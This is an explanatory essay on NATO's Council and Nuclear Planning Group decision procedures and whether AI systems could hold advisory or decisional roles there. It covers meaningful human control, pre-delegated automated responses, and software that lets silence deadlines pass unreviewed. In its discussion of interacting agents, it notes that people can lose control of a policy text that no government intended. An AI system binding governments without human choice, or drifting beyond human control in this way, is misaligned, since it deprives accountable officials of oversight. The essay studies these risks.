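# Could artificial intelligence make decisions in NATO's North Atlantic Council or Nuclear Planning Group?

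## How do the North Atlantic Council and the Nuclear Planning Group reach decisions?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a political and military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members, called Allies, make their most important collective decisions in two bodies. The North Atlantic Council (the Council) is the alliance's principal political decision-making body and can consider anything NATO does. The Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) is its senior body for nuclear deterrence. Governments decide by consensus in both bodies, which at NATO means that a decision stands if no Ally objects, without a vote. NATO is developing artificial intelligence (AI) tools to inform its political decisions, but under its published plans, governments still make the decisions. Whether an AI system could ever make them depends partly on where in the existing procedure decisions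 are made.

### Who sits in each body, and what it decides

The treaty that founded NATO in 1949 created the Council and gave it the power to set up subsidiary bodies. Every Ally has a seat, normally filled by an ambassador whose formal title is permanent representative. The ambassadors meet at least once a week, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)* (2024). Foreign ministers usually take their places twice a year and defence ministers three times, and presidents and prime ministers occasionally meet at a summit. Ambassadors can adopt any decision their leaders could, and it carries the same force.

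Leo Michel, who directed NATO policy in the office of the US Secretary of Defense from 2000 to 2002, estimates that NATO makes thousands of decisions a year. His memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), *NATO decision-making* (2024), sorts them into five groups: setting broad political and military strategy, deciding military posture and planning, authorising and overseeing operations, managing staff and agencies, and funding shared assets and operations. Most of these decisions are undramatic, but the same consensus rule applies to approving a budget and launching a military operation.

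The Council leaves consultation and decisions on nuclear matters to the NPG. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026), the NPG's remit covers nuclear policy, doctrine, planning, force posture, capabilities and exercises. It also includes the safety and security of the weapons, and the systems that Allies would use to consult about them and commanders would use to control them. The NPG usually meets at the level of defence ministers. All the Allies except France belong to it, and of those 31 countries only the United States and the United Kingdom own nuclear weapons.

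NPG meetings typically produce direction for further work. Pala (2026) reported in *NATO says alliance's strategic nuclear forces remain 'supreme guarantee' of allied security* that ministers agreed in June 2026 to keep modernising the alliance's nuclear capabilities and to strengthen its capacity for nuclear planning. Using a nuclear weapon is different because it also involves the national powers of the US president and the British prime minister.

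Defence ministers set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, on the recommendation of a special committee under the American defence secretary Robert McNamara. At first, only seven countries sat in it at a time. The United States, the United Kingdom, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, while other eligible countries took one-year turns in the remaining three. The group worked out nuclear policy in detail, and a second committee, open to every Ally, met once a year until 1973 to review and formally approve its proposals. The rotation ended in 1979, and every participating country has had a seat since.

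France chooses not to take part in the NPG. It withdrew from NATO's integrated military structure, the system of joint commands, in 1966, and the NPG was originally open only to countries inside that structure. France rejoined the military structures in 2009 but stayed out of the NPG because, as Michel explains, it insists on strict autonomy in decisions about its own nuclear forces. It has kept that autonomy in its recent effort to involve European partners in its deterrent. Ten countries had joined by September 2026, but the French president alone decides on use, according to The Straits Times' *Finland joins France’s nuclear deterrent initiative* (2026). Michel doubts that France's absence matters much to the NPG's work. France keeps its seat in the Council, where he counts it among the leading advocates of a strong nuclear posture.

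### From a draft to a decision

The North Atlantic Treaty contains almost nothing about how Allies should make decisions. It requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member but does not include the general rule of consensus, as NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) points out. Allies have followed this rule in practice since 1949 and have built working habits around it.

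If NATO wanted a common policy on protecting undersea cables, the Secretary General, who is its top civil servant, or any Ally could propose one. In practice, the International Staff, about 1,000 civilians who work at NATO's headquarters in Brussels, usually takes the lead. According to NATO's *International Staff* (2024), they come only from member countries, owe their allegiance to the organisation while they serve, and write policy papers, background notes and reports for the Council and its committees. They cannot approve a policy, but they often write the first draft that governments then debate, and that draft does much to determine which options are discussed.

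Before the staff formally propose the cable policy, they and the interested Allies consult the others in working groups, in talks between delegations, and in meetings in the capitals. They do this to find out who might object and to try out compromises while positions can still change.

The draft then goes to a committee, where every Ally taking part in that field of NATO's work is represented. National experts travel to Brussels every day to join these committees. Committees also decide by consensus, down to what NATO's *Committees* (2024) calls "the most obscure working group", so a single government can hold up a paragraph long before any ambassador sees it. If a committee cannot agree, the text may go to the deputy permanent representatives. NATO's *Deputies Committee* (2022) says their committee is responsible for "trouble-shooting" issues on which the specialists have failed to reach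 consensus.

National representatives speak for their governments at every stage. A permanent representative acts on instructions from the capital, explains the government's position to colleagues, and reports back on what the others think and where agreement is forming. The government may then adjust the instructions. The smallest delegation has fewer than six staff and the largest about 200, according to NATO (2024). Experts from home can help a small delegation, but it cannot follow every committee as closely as a large one does, and it probably relies more on papers written by others.

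When the cable policy reaches the Council, the ambassadors may agree to it at a meeting. Often, though, a representative cannot give their government's official position on the spot because the capital has not yet approved the exact wording. The chair can then use the silence procedure, circulating the text with a deadline. The text is approved if no Ally objects in writing by then. If an Ally objects, or "breaks silence", the proposal normally returns to the relevant committee, where officials look for wording that the objecting government can accept. The chair may then circulate the text again.

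By tradition, NATO does not publicly name the governments that break silence. But governments leak the names when it suits them, as they did in February 2003, when France, Germany and Belgium blocked planning for the defence of Türkiye.

The time this takes varies widely. *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis, 2003), a report for the US Congress, gives an example from the 1990s, based on interviews. A working group of colonels met for eight months to settle which forces Allies would send to Bosnia for peace operations and what those forces would do. The Military Committee, which represents the Allies' chiefs of defence, approved the resulting document and sent it to the Council, where national representatives refined the language again before approving it. Each government therefore had two chances to change the text, one through its officers and one through its diplomats.

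### Decisions about military operations

For crises, NATO has a more formal process in which the Council makes several separate decisions. A NATO account from when the alliance had 30 members divides this process into six phases, which may overlap.

The process begins with a warning from NATO's intelligence system, an Ally or a partner. The Council can decide that the matter needs no further attention, ask for closer monitoring, consider early diplomatic and precautionary steps, or order a full assessment. If it orders the assessment, political and military committees study the crisis and advise on what it means for the alliance. Meanwhile, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the officer who commands NATO operations, develops a response strategy. This work makes up the second and third phases. At the end of the third, the Council may choose one of the response options and direct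 the military authorities to plan for it.

Military planners call a worked-out option of this kind a course of action. Choosing one for planning does not yet commit NATO to military action. In the fourth phase, SACEUR writes a concept of operations and then a full operations plan. The Military Committee endorses them and the Council approves them, but NATO sends no forces until the Council gives a further formal authorisation to execute the plan. Regular reviews during the fifth phase, the operation itself, may lead to recommendations that the Council change the operation. The sixth phase covers the handover to other authorities and the withdrawal.

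Commanders and committees do nearly all the analytical work in this sequence, assessing the crisis, devising the options and writing the plans. Governments take part at a few points where the process cannot continue until the Council explicitly agrees. Under NATO's stated rule, no decision on planning a deployment or using forces can go ahead without that political authorisation.

### Most of the deciding happens before the Council meets

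Michel writes in the FOI memo that most decision-making occurs before issues reach the Council. By the time a text reaches the ambassadors, officials from every interested country have usually read several versions of it, and the remaining disagreements are few and well known. NATO (2023) says its negotiations are usually quick because members consult one another so regularly that they often know each other's positions in advance.

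Some of this early work takes place outside NATO's committees. During the 1980s and 1990s, senior American, British, French and German officials met informally as the "Quad" to discuss sensitive issues before raising them with the rest of the alliance. Italy resented its exclusion, and the four began to include Italian officials case by case. In the early 2000s, American officials took offence at suggestions that members of the European Union should consult among themselves first and perhaps act as a bloc. These disputes suggest that governments thought some of the real choices were made before the Council met.

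A proposal can also fail during preparation. When foreign ministers met in Brussels to discuss Russian hybrid attacks on Allies, officials had considered a joint statement of condemnation but dropped the idea before drafting began because the governments disagreed too much, according to BolNews' *NATO Divided Over Russia Threats Amid Brussels Talks*. There was therefore no text for a government to block by breaking silence.

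Under Article 4 of the treaty, any member that considers its territory, independence or security under threat can skip much of the preparation and bring the matter straight to the Council for consultation. Allies had done so nine times by September 2025, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025). The article guarantees only consultation, and the Allies must still reach a consensus before NATO can act.

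### Consensus is not a unanimous vote

NATO says the Council's decisions rest on "unanimity and common accord", while Gallis insists that consensus differs from unanimity and that NATO does not seek unanimity. They agree on the procedure but use "unanimity" differently. NATO uses it for an outcome, a policy that all the members accept, while Gallis uses it for a method in which each government must actively vote in favour, as he says the European Union requires when it admits a new member. NATO requires no such vote, only that no government objects.

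The difference between voting for a decision and not objecting to it has determined whether NATO could act. In 1999, when the alliance considered bombing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia over its conduct in Kosovo, polls found 95 percent of the Greek public opposed to NATO intervention. The Greek government was also deeply uncomfortable and would have struggled to vote for the war, but it didn't have to. It knew that its allies wanted to act and chose not to break silence, so the operation went ahead. Greece then stayed out of the combat missions, which it was free to do because joining a consensus to launch an operation carries no firm obligation to take part.

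The silence procedure makes it even easier for a government to acquiesce. By letting the deadline pass, the government avoids a confrontation and gives reporters less reason to describe it as at odds with its allies. Gallis adds that the procedure works best when only one government has doubts, since that government would have to object alone in a signed letter. In the 2003 dispute over Türkiye, three governments signed objections, so none of them had to act alone.

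Allies cannot formally abstain, because there is no vote, but they have sometimes improvised something close to it. In the 1980s, according to an opinion piece from the Atlantic Council, a couple of holdouts would occasionally "reserve their positions" in footnotes to a decision that went ahead without their full support. Otherwise a government either objects or consents, and NATO treats silence as consent, whether the government supports the cable policy or no one there got round to reading it.

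Only the member governments have the authority to take decisions (NATO, 2024), and neither the Secretary General nor his staff can overrule an Ally. The Secretary General chairs both the Council and the NPG, can propose items for discussion, and spends much of his time steering governments towards agreement. Mark Rutte, a former Dutch prime minister, has held the post since October 2024. He has some influence over the result because he can telephone a reluctant head of government, suggest a compromise or choose when to start a silence procedure.

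### The advisers beneath the Nuclear Planning Group

Defence ministers who meet as the NPG depend on preparation at least as much as the ambassadors do. Two committees supply most of it.

The NPG Staff Group consists of members of the national delegations in Brussels and is led by a senior official of the International Staff. It does the detailed work between ministerial meetings, gives political advice on nuclear deterrence, and makes sure others carry out what ministers asked for.

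The High Level Group, made up of national policy directors from the capitals, is the senior advisory body on nuclear policy, planning and force posture. Since 1998–99 it has also dealt with the safety and security of the weapons. An American official always chairs it, whereas members of the International Staff chair most other NATO committees. A working group of officials from capitals and delegations advises it and takes up specific issues at its direction. A question about the security of a weapons store might pass through the working group and then the High Level Group before a minister considers it briefly.

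The United States owns the nuclear bombs that it keeps in Europe under NATO's sharing arrangements, and it also chairs the High Level Group, which advises the other members about them. Ministers from countries without nuclear weapons have few comparable sources of expertise at home. This arrangement may well give Washington more influence over the NPG's choices than its members' formal equality suggests, although the group's advice binds no one until the ministers adopt it by consensus.

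Software can contribute to this kind of advice. A decision-support system gathers or analyses information, or recommends an option, and leaves the choice to people. It may include a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to analyse and produce language. Such a model can summarise a long report or draft a policy paper. An AI agent, often built around a language model, carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, without a person directing each step. If an official wanted to compare the Allies' positions on the cable policy, an agent could find the documents, read them and write the comparison.

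## What would count as an AI making a decision there?

An AI agent has a decisional role if its output takes effect as the decision of the Council, the Group or one Ally without a further human choice. In an advisory role, its output binds nobody until an authorised person adopts it. For example, an official might ask an agent to compare the Allies' positions on the cable policy. The official can correct the resulting document, ignore it or pass it on without committing any government to anything.

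The words "or of one Ally" matter because the Council's consensus consists of 32 national positions. A system that settled one government's position while people settled the other 31 would have made a national decision, but not the Council's. A system that somehow decided for the NPG would not have released a nuclear weapon either. According to a NATO factsheet that Michel quotes in the FOI memo, release requires the American and British authorisations as well as the group's explicit approval.

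An AI drafter could have as much influence as the International Staff and still be advisory by this definition, because influencing a decision is different from making it. Economists would say that the AI had real authority without formal authority.

### Six possible roles

AI could take six roles in these bodies, listed here in order of increasing formal power. A role with less formal power may still have more influence. For example, a search tool that misses one intelligence report could change a decision more than an agent that negotiates minor wording.

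The most modest role for an AI is finding information. A system might search NATO's archive for everything Allies have said about undersea cables and give an official the ten most relevant papers. The official can refuse to use any of them, and whatever they then write is their own work. The weakness is that the system could leave out an important paper, and an official who doesn't notice can't correct the omission.

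If a model drafts the cable policy itself, more people can reject its work. The responsible staff member can rewrite the draft, and any government can object in committee or in the Council. The text remains a staff paper until the Council agrees to it. NATO then regards it as the collective will of all its sovereign members, regardless of who or what wrote it.

A system that recommends a course of action also compares the options and puts one forward. NATO intends its PM-ADM project to support this kind of work. *Political Military Assisted Decision Making (PM-ADM)*, NATO's request for ideas from governments, companies and universities, sets out a plan in which options for dealing with a threat go to the Council "for selection and approval". The ambassadors can pick a different option, ask for more or do nothing, and the choice is the Council's. But they will probably choose from the list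 in front of them, so whoever or whatever compiles it has some power over the result.

An AI agent could also negotiate for one delegation. A foreign ministry might give it a range of acceptable wordings for the cable policy and let it exchange proposals with other delegations. If the ambassador has to approve the final text, the agent's role is still advisory, although it would be awkward to withdraw a concession that others had already relied on. If the ministry has agreed in advance to accept anything within the range, the agent's acceptance is that Ally's decision, though any other Ally can still refuse the text.

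Governments at NATO also bargain over more than the text. Dial (2022), in *To Protect the Pledge*, writes that they make formal and informal side payments to move a proposal forward, trading resources for political or military gain. An agent with authority to offer such payments could commit its government's resources as well as agree to wording.

Allies could instead agree on a rule beforehand and let a system apply it. The Council might decide that NATO ships will sail to any place where two cables fail within a day, and let a monitoring system send the order. This would be pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance to act when stated conditions are met. Human commanders can also receive such authority. In his memo, Michel anticipated new powers for SACEUR to move forces or raise their readiness, while the Council kept the decision to use them. Governments can refuse the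 rule when the Council considers it, but afterwards they can stop a response only if the rule lets them cancel it. The response is the Council's act, although the system determines when it happens.

An AI system would have the most formal power if it held a seat or a veto. A government might appoint a system as its permanent representative and let it form positions without instructions. Those positions would be the Ally's acts, and the government could prevent them only by limiting or ending the appointment. Or the system might sit in its own right as a 33rd member, so that its objection could block something every government wanted. No government could overrule that objection, and it would not be any government's act. Even then, the system could not decide for the Council by itself, because consensus lets a member block a decision but not impose one.

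### Three tests

Calling a system an "assistant" does not show which role it has. Three questions help to find out.

One test is whether the AI's output binds without further human choice, which depends on what happens if everybody does nothing. A recommendation has no effect unless someone acts on it, whereas a text in a silence procedure becomes NATO policy if no ally objects, even if nobody has read it.

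A person can realistically reject an AI's proposal only if they have the authority to refuse, enough time and knowledge to see a reason for refusing, and an acceptable alternative. In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium were able to reject a proposal to plan Türkiye's defence. Gallis's report for the Congressional Research Service (2003) explains that they thought agreeing would amount to accepting that Iraq had impeded UN weapons inspections, which they considered unproven, and would provide a pretext for war. They objected to what agreement would mean politically, so an official who only checked the proposal for factual errors would not have found their reason for refusing.

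JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, takes the usual military position in its AI handbook that humans are accountable and AI systems are not. For the Council's decisions, the members of 32 governments answer to their parliaments and voters.

The person named to answer for a decision may have had no real chance to change it. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish use the existing term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose role in a system is mainly to absorb the blame. They work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, but their paper does not represent the ministry's policy.

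An AI is making decisions, rather than advising, if its output is binding. How much the human role matters depends on whether people can realistically reject that output and be held accountable for the result. A minister who has five minutes to approve a text and no one to consult is still making a choice, though a poor one.

### Four hard cases

**A text passes because nobody breaks silence.** Suppose a model writes the cable policy, a staff member circulates it, and the deadline passes without an objection. The Allies made this decision and the model advised, even though no government expressly said yes. A person chose to circulate the text, every government had the authority to stop it, and NATO's rules treat their silence as consent. The same would be true if an official had written the draft.

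The quality of the governments' decision depends on whether anyone read the text. A small delegation may assume that a larger one has checked the details, and if every delegation relies on another in this way, the text goes unchecked. The governments could still realistically have rejected it, but none of them used the chance. If the software had also circulated the text by itself, a NATO policy could come into force without any person having made a choice about it, which would be hard to describe as anything but an AI decision.

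**An ambassador reads out a position that a model wrote.** The Ally made the decision if somebody with authority in the capital, such as the minister, read and approved the position before it became an instruction. The model's authorship matters little, because ambassadors already act on instructions that other people wrote.

But suppose the ministry's software sends its positions straight to Brussels as instructions. The ambassador is then the only person involved, and is not free to disregard them. An ambassador who can telephone home to question the instructions has a real but weak chance to reject the software's output. If the ambassador has to deliver whatever arrives, the software has made the Ally's decision, even though a human announces it. The government would still have to answer for the position.

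**A national system lets a deadline lapse.** A foreign ministry might use software to sort the many texts that arrive under silence procedures, alerting officials to the sensitive ones and letting the rest pass. The Ally consents to each text the software lets pass, though no person chose to consent to it. By the definition above, this is a decisional role, and it is probably the easiest of the four cases to create by accident. It needs no change to NATO's rules, and the other Allies would have no way of noticing, because the software produces no output visible outside the ministry when it lets a text pass.

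The sorting software makes a decision because it selects which texts the government will accept. If a computer failure had hidden the text from officials, the Ally would have consented in the same way, but it would only have missed a deadline.

A mistaken silence by the software is also more serious than a mistaken objection. Others can see an objection, and a mistaken one mainly causes delay, whereas a mistaken silence binds the Ally, which would then need everyone else's agreement to change the text. The ministry could require an official to approve every silence, but it would then lose much of the time it bought the software to save. Sending a named official a list of the texts due to pass, a few days before each deadline, would take less time and give that official a realistic chance to reject the result, but only if the official read the list.

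**A system triggers a response under a condition that the Council approved earlier.** In the example of the ships, people made the general decision and the system's output puts it into effect. No one makes a further choice between the output and the order, so the system's role is decisional. How much it decides depends on the wording of the condition. Checking whether two cables have failed within a day is close to taking a measurement. If the condition were that a hostile state had cut them, the system would be answering a question that ambassadors would otherwise argue about and their governments might never agree on.

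Rejection is also harder to arrange for 32 governments than for one commander. If cancelling the response takes a consensus, a single Ally that wants the ships to sail can keep the order in force. If any one Ally can cancel, each has a second veto, and the response is less certain than it would appear from the rule. The Council would have to choose between these arrangements when it wrote the rule. Accountability would also be less direct, because a government that took office after the Council adopted the rule would have to answer for a condition its predecessor had accepted.

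### A vocabulary made for weapons

Discussions of military AI usually describe the human role in terms of a control loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene while it acts on its own. CEPA, a Washington think tank, defines on-the-loop control more narrowly, as the ability to abort an action, and says that humans off the loop have no control.

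The loop terms describe where a person stands in a process, but not whether that person has enough understanding or time to affect the outcome. "Meaningful human control", a term that the campaign group Article 36 popularised in debates on autonomous weapons, is an attempt to cover both. Its opposite is nominal human control, where people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and have little or no power over what happens.

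Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve experts, from fields including the military, engineering and philosophy, and found that they agreed only in part on what makes control meaningful. On one philosophical account, control is meaningful only if a responsible person can exert it and the system's behaviour follows the relevant human reasons. Calvert (2025) draws on this account in a framework for autonomous systems generally.

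The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* treats control as a property of people, organisations and technology working together, which needs attention from a system's design through to its use. It distinguishes real-time control from control set beforehand, control by one person from control shared by several, and direct from indirect control. The report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

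The group offers 17 possible methods for keeping human control, including design guidelines, measures of how well people understand a situation, and training for organisations. It found wide agreement that human control is necessary but disagreement about what it involves in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. It concluded that no single solution fits every case. The methods are candidates for further research, and NATO has not made them binding on the Council's procedures.

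Boardman and McNeish, who draw on the same group's work, give its working description of human control. People must be able to make informed choices, early enough to influence an AI system, so that they can bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. An earlier NATO team had broken this ability down into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
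- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and intervene
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave and what its surroundings will do to it.

These dimensions are useful for judging whether a government can realistically reject an output. An official facing a silence deadline needs time, an understanding of the issue, and some idea of how the software chose what to flag. The loop terms fit the Council less well. With a weapon, "human in the loop" normally refers to a particular operator at a particular moment. At NATO, people take part at every stage, so the phrase would cover almost any arrangement, including one where an ambassador reads out an instruction that nobody approved.

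Under the silence procedure, a text takes effect unless a government objects. Governments are therefore "on the loop", like an operator who supervises an autonomous weapon and can step in to stop it. They have worked this way for decades with drafts written by human staff, and the decisions are still theirs. If software wrote the draft instead, the fact that governments were on the loop would not by itself show that the software was making the decision.

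A deeper problem is that the working description assumes people know which effects they want. A weapon's operator has a commander's intent to follow, but the Council has no commander, and its members meet largely to work out what they want. In 2003, one Ally wanted planning for Türkiye's defence and three others opposed it. A system that had to follow "the relevant human reasons" would first have needed someone to say whose reasons were relevant, which was what the Allies were disputing.

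Some of the military work does apply here. Boardman and McNeish think many of the principles apply beyond weapons, and their account of control set in advance fits the example of the ships. They argue that such control is meaningful only if people think through the moral, ethical and legal contingencies before the system acts. They also warn that people can keep control of each individual system and still lose it when several systems interact. Several foreign ministries might use agents to revise the cable policy in reply to one another, with an official in each capital checking only the changes made by that ministry's own agent. Each official could then have proper control of one agent, but the agents could still produce a text that no government intended.

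## What does AI already do for the Council?

AI helps some staff whose work can reach the Council, but NATO does not appear to have put into service any AI system that advises the ambassadors directly. It has been developing one, called Political-Military Assisted Decision Making (PM-ADM), since 2019. Staff already use AI tools for more routine tasks, such as sorting incoming letters, searching archives and answering questions about documents.

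### PM-ADM from 2019 to 2024

PM-ADM belongs to Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's future capabilities. In *NATO's Assisted Decision Making* (October 2019), the command used "assisted decision making" to mean giving decision-makers as much timely information as possible. It was starting to experiment with tools for this and hoped that machine learning and simulation would help NATO develop political and military options faster in a crisis.

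The Council too recognised, in political guidance of 2019, that the alliance could benefit from assisted decision-making, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Request for Information RFI-ACT-SACT-23-134*, which invited ideas for PM-ADM. The command's later article *Revolutionizing NATO Decision-Making* (2023) traces this to the London summit of the same year as the guidance. In both accounts, the problem was that ambassadors struggle to follow how political, military, economic and social events affect one another. They wanted help understanding a situation, and neither account mentions a wish for software that would choose a response.

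In July 2022, the Military Committee approved requirements for PM-ADM to produce strategic assessments, spot threats early and develop "comprehensive political-military options". NATO's process for acquiring shared capabilities has six stages and at least four points at which its governing bodies must agree to continue. By approving the requirements, the committee cleared the first, but it did not order or pay for a system.

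The command held a workshop in Norfolk that December, where companies demonstrated products they already sold. It planned to submit a more detailed paper on the requirements in the second quarter of 2023, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *The Political-Military Assisted Decision Making (PM-ADM) Workshop* (2022). It submitted the paper in October 2023, at least three months late, and by then had also briefed the permanent representatives on the concept.

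The request for information followed, with answers due by 15 February 2024. The command wanted to know whether it should adopt a system that an Ally already had, buy one, or have one built. It described NATO's way of running crisis operations as "a largely manual process" and stressed that it had not committed to buying anything.

### How the system would work

Allied Command Transformation divides the development of PM-ADM into three phases. The first builds the means to collect and manage data, the second turns the data into an understanding of the situation, and the third adds prediction and the testing of possible responses.

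If an undersea cable failed off an Ally's coast, PM-ADM would take in reports around the clock from open sources, older NATO systems and reference databases, and use language-processing software to extract facts from the text. Among the databases, the command mentions Wikipedia and Janes, a commercial publisher of defence intelligence.

The system would then compare these facts with a model of what matters to NATO. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2025) calls this model an ontology, meaning an organised description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. A small ontology for the cable policy might include ships, companies, states and cables, with relations such as "owns", "controls" and "connects". PM-ADM would store individual facts in this form, as points joined by arrows, and would add new information if it might affect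 NATO's strategic priorities. It would probably add a cable failure near an Ally, but might leave out a similar failure on the other side of the world.

Storing facts this way lets software draw conclusions from them by formal rules. If the system has recorded that a company owns the ship that was above the cable, and that a foreign government controls the company, a rule could let it infer that the government has a link to the ship. It would then store this conclusion too. AI agents would also look for gaps, such as a ship with no known owner, and suggest ways to fill them.

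An analyst can trace a rule-based conclusion back to the facts behind it and check each one, which is an advantage over simply asking a language model what happened. But the system also reasons from its own earlier conclusions, so if it misreads a news report about who owns the ship, the mistake could spread to conclusions that nobody connects with the report.

In the third phase, users would develop courses of action and test them against the system's predictions. The options could combine diplomatic, military, economic, financial and other measures. For the cable, they might include a formal protest, naval patrols, sanctions on the shipping company and a criminal investigation. A diagram in the request shows planners and analysts working with the software to produce a recommended course of action. The options then go to the Council, and NATO's forces receive direction only after the Council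 chooses one.

PM-ADM would therefore have an advisory role, and the ambassadors might never use the software themselves. The first performance requirement is that "the user" should be able to assist the Council's decision-making, so the user is someone who works for the Council. Staff at NATO headquarters, in the member countries and at SHAPE, SACEUR's headquarters, would use the results alongside their existing methods.

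Someone would still have to tell the system what NATO's interests are and how serious a risk must be to warrant a response. The command expects analysts to set the "thresholds for decision criteria". If they set a threshold too high, the ambassadors might never receive options for responding to a threat. These settings matter because the 32 governments rank NATO's interests differently. Governments could review the settings in a committee, as they review policy papers, but the command's published design includes no such step.

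### Would it help governments agree faster?

Allied Command Transformation expects PM-ADM to help the Council in "reaching consensus faster" and making better-informed decisions. In the request for information, it says ambassadors would understand the situation better, compare options, and see the likely effects of a decision, including unintended ones.

AI analysis could help when governments disagree because they have different information. If two capitals disagree about which ship was near the cable, a shared picture with its sources attached might settle the question before anyone drafts a statement. It would help less when governments agree on the facts but want different things. In the 2003 dispute over Türkiye, for example, a better forecast of the threat would not have removed the three governments' objections. A longer list of unintended effects might even slow the Council down by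 giving each government more reasons to hesitate.

PM-ADM would more plausibly save time in the staff work before the Council meets. The command expects automation to shorten individual steps, and software could compare possible forces for an operation faster than a working group can. But the colonels who spent eight months on the Bosnia mission were also negotiating what their countries would contribute, and nobody could have automated that without authority from the governments.

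A fair test of PM-ADM would give two groups of national representatives the same crisis, let only one group use the tool, and compare how long each group took to agree and what it agreed to. NATO does not appear to have published such a test. Allied Command Transformation has tried generative AI in strategic wargames, using it to simulate both sides' choices, help players with difficult decisions and assess their play. These experiments could show whether the tools help people explore a crisis, but the command has not reported that they help governments reach consensus.

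### Still in development

PM-ADM was probably still in development in late 2026. NATO's latest detailed account of it, an April 2025 article by Allied Command Transformation, describes the system's design and aims but does not mention anyone at NATO headquarters using it. NATO does not seem to have announced a contract or a delivery since then. The requirements paper was late in 2023, but the command has not published a delivery date for the whole system, so it is hard to tell whether the project is behind schedule.

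More recently, the command presented two other tools at the 2026 summit, according to JATEC's *Building Operational Advantage*. SINBAD uses commercial satellites to detect visible changes in areas of interest, and MAINSAIL combines data to improve awareness of what is happening from the seabed to space. Either might help establish what happened to a cable, but PM-ADM is the project meant to help work out what 32 governments should do about it.

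NATO's military side has gone further than the Council in adopting AI. Its commanders have the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform for combining and analysing military data. According to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, NATO's security board has approved the system for the alliance's classified network, and the colonel in charge says that staff may use it for exercises and real missions. SHAPE plans to extend it to all the headquarters under its command. The military side may be ahead partly because a commander can order subordinate headquarters to adopt a system, while nobody can order 32 national delegations to do so.

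### The tools that staff use now

Allied Command Transformation describes three AI tools that help staff with documents. They come closest to AI already used in the Council's support system, although the command developed them for NATO personnel in general.

AI FELIX started as a tool for handling official correspondence. Staff used to read each incoming document, record its author, subject and security classification, and forward it to the right team. FELIX now does this for hundreds of documents a day with little human input. It combines machine learning with fixed rules, and the command trained it on tens of thousands of documents. It has also labelled NATO's older archives, making them easier to search.

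NATO says that FELIX cut processing time by 80 percent and that it labels documents better than people do. NATO does not explain how it measured either result. The 80 percent figure covers only the time spent sorting documents, not how long NATO takes to make decisions. Several commands now use FELIX, and NATO expects it to reach more than 20,000 users. FELIX's mistakes could still matter, because an official who never receives a warning about a cable cannot put it in a briefing.

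AIDA is a chatbot that runs on NATO's classified network. When a staff officer asks a question, it searches hundreds of thousands of files for relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer with references to those passages, so the officer can check it against the original documents. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

The command wants to add document drafting to AIDA, and it envisages each staff officer working with a team of AI agents that research a subject, write briefings, coordinate feedback and prepare finished papers. If the International Staff worked this way on the cable policy, agents could assemble the background, draft the text and collect the delegations' comments. This would automate much of the preparation that shapes the Council's choices without changing the Council's own procedure.

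AI CLAIRE helps the people who maintain NATO's standards and military doctrine find related documents that need updating. It searches by meaning as well as by exact words, so a search for "cable protection" could also find a passage about "securing seabed infrastructure". In 2025 the command still called it an emerging capability.

NATO's descriptions of these tools don't mention ambassadors, national delegations or ministers using them. The command offers them across the NATO Enterprise, meaning the alliance's own commands, agencies and staffs. Delegations work for their governments, so each government decides which AI its diplomats use. AIDA's answers could still reach a minister indirectly, if a staff officer uses one in a paper that a committee then sends up to the Council. The minister might not know that AI had contributed to the paper, and the officials who handled it might not have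 checked it properly.

### What NATO's rules require

NATO's AI strategy of 2021 commits the alliance and its members to six principles for using AI in defence:

- **Lawfulness.** They will develop and use AI in line with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** They will use appropriate judgement and care, and "clear human responsibility" will apply.
- **Explainability and traceability.** People must be able to understand and review an application to an appropriate degree.
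- **Reliability.** Each application needs explicit, well-defined uses, and must pass tests for them.
- **Governability.** People must be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation.** Developers and users must try to reduce unintended bias.

The principles apply to every type of AI application, so they would cover PM-ADM. NATO also promised to assess a system's risks or effects before deploying it. But the principles would not clearly prevent an AI from making decisions. "Clear human responsibility" means that someone must answer for the result, which is possible even if no person made the final choice. If a monitoring system sent ships under a rule the Council had approved, the governments would still be responsible for the order. Governability would require a way to stop the system, but the Council could provide one and leave the rest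 automatic.

The reliability principle could be a stronger obstacle. Engineers can define what it means to detect a broken cable and measure how often a system gets it right. But a system that recommended responses to any crisis would hardly have a well-defined use.

The Allies revised the strategy in 2024, after generative AI became widely available. They wanted NATO to adopt such technologies as soon as possible where suitable, and they planned a network of test centres, common standards and templates for assessing AI systems. They also said that accountability in teams of people and machines needed attention. The Data and AI Review Board oversees responsible use across the alliance and helps to carry out the strategy. Allied Command Transformation co-chairs the board with the Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber. Because the command is also developing PM-ADM, it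 helps to lead the body that oversees its own project, which makes the review less independent than it might be.

The published summaries of the two strategies contain no rule specifically about political decisions. Such a rule may have seemed unnecessary, since the principles leave existing obligations in place and the Council already decides by consensus among governments.

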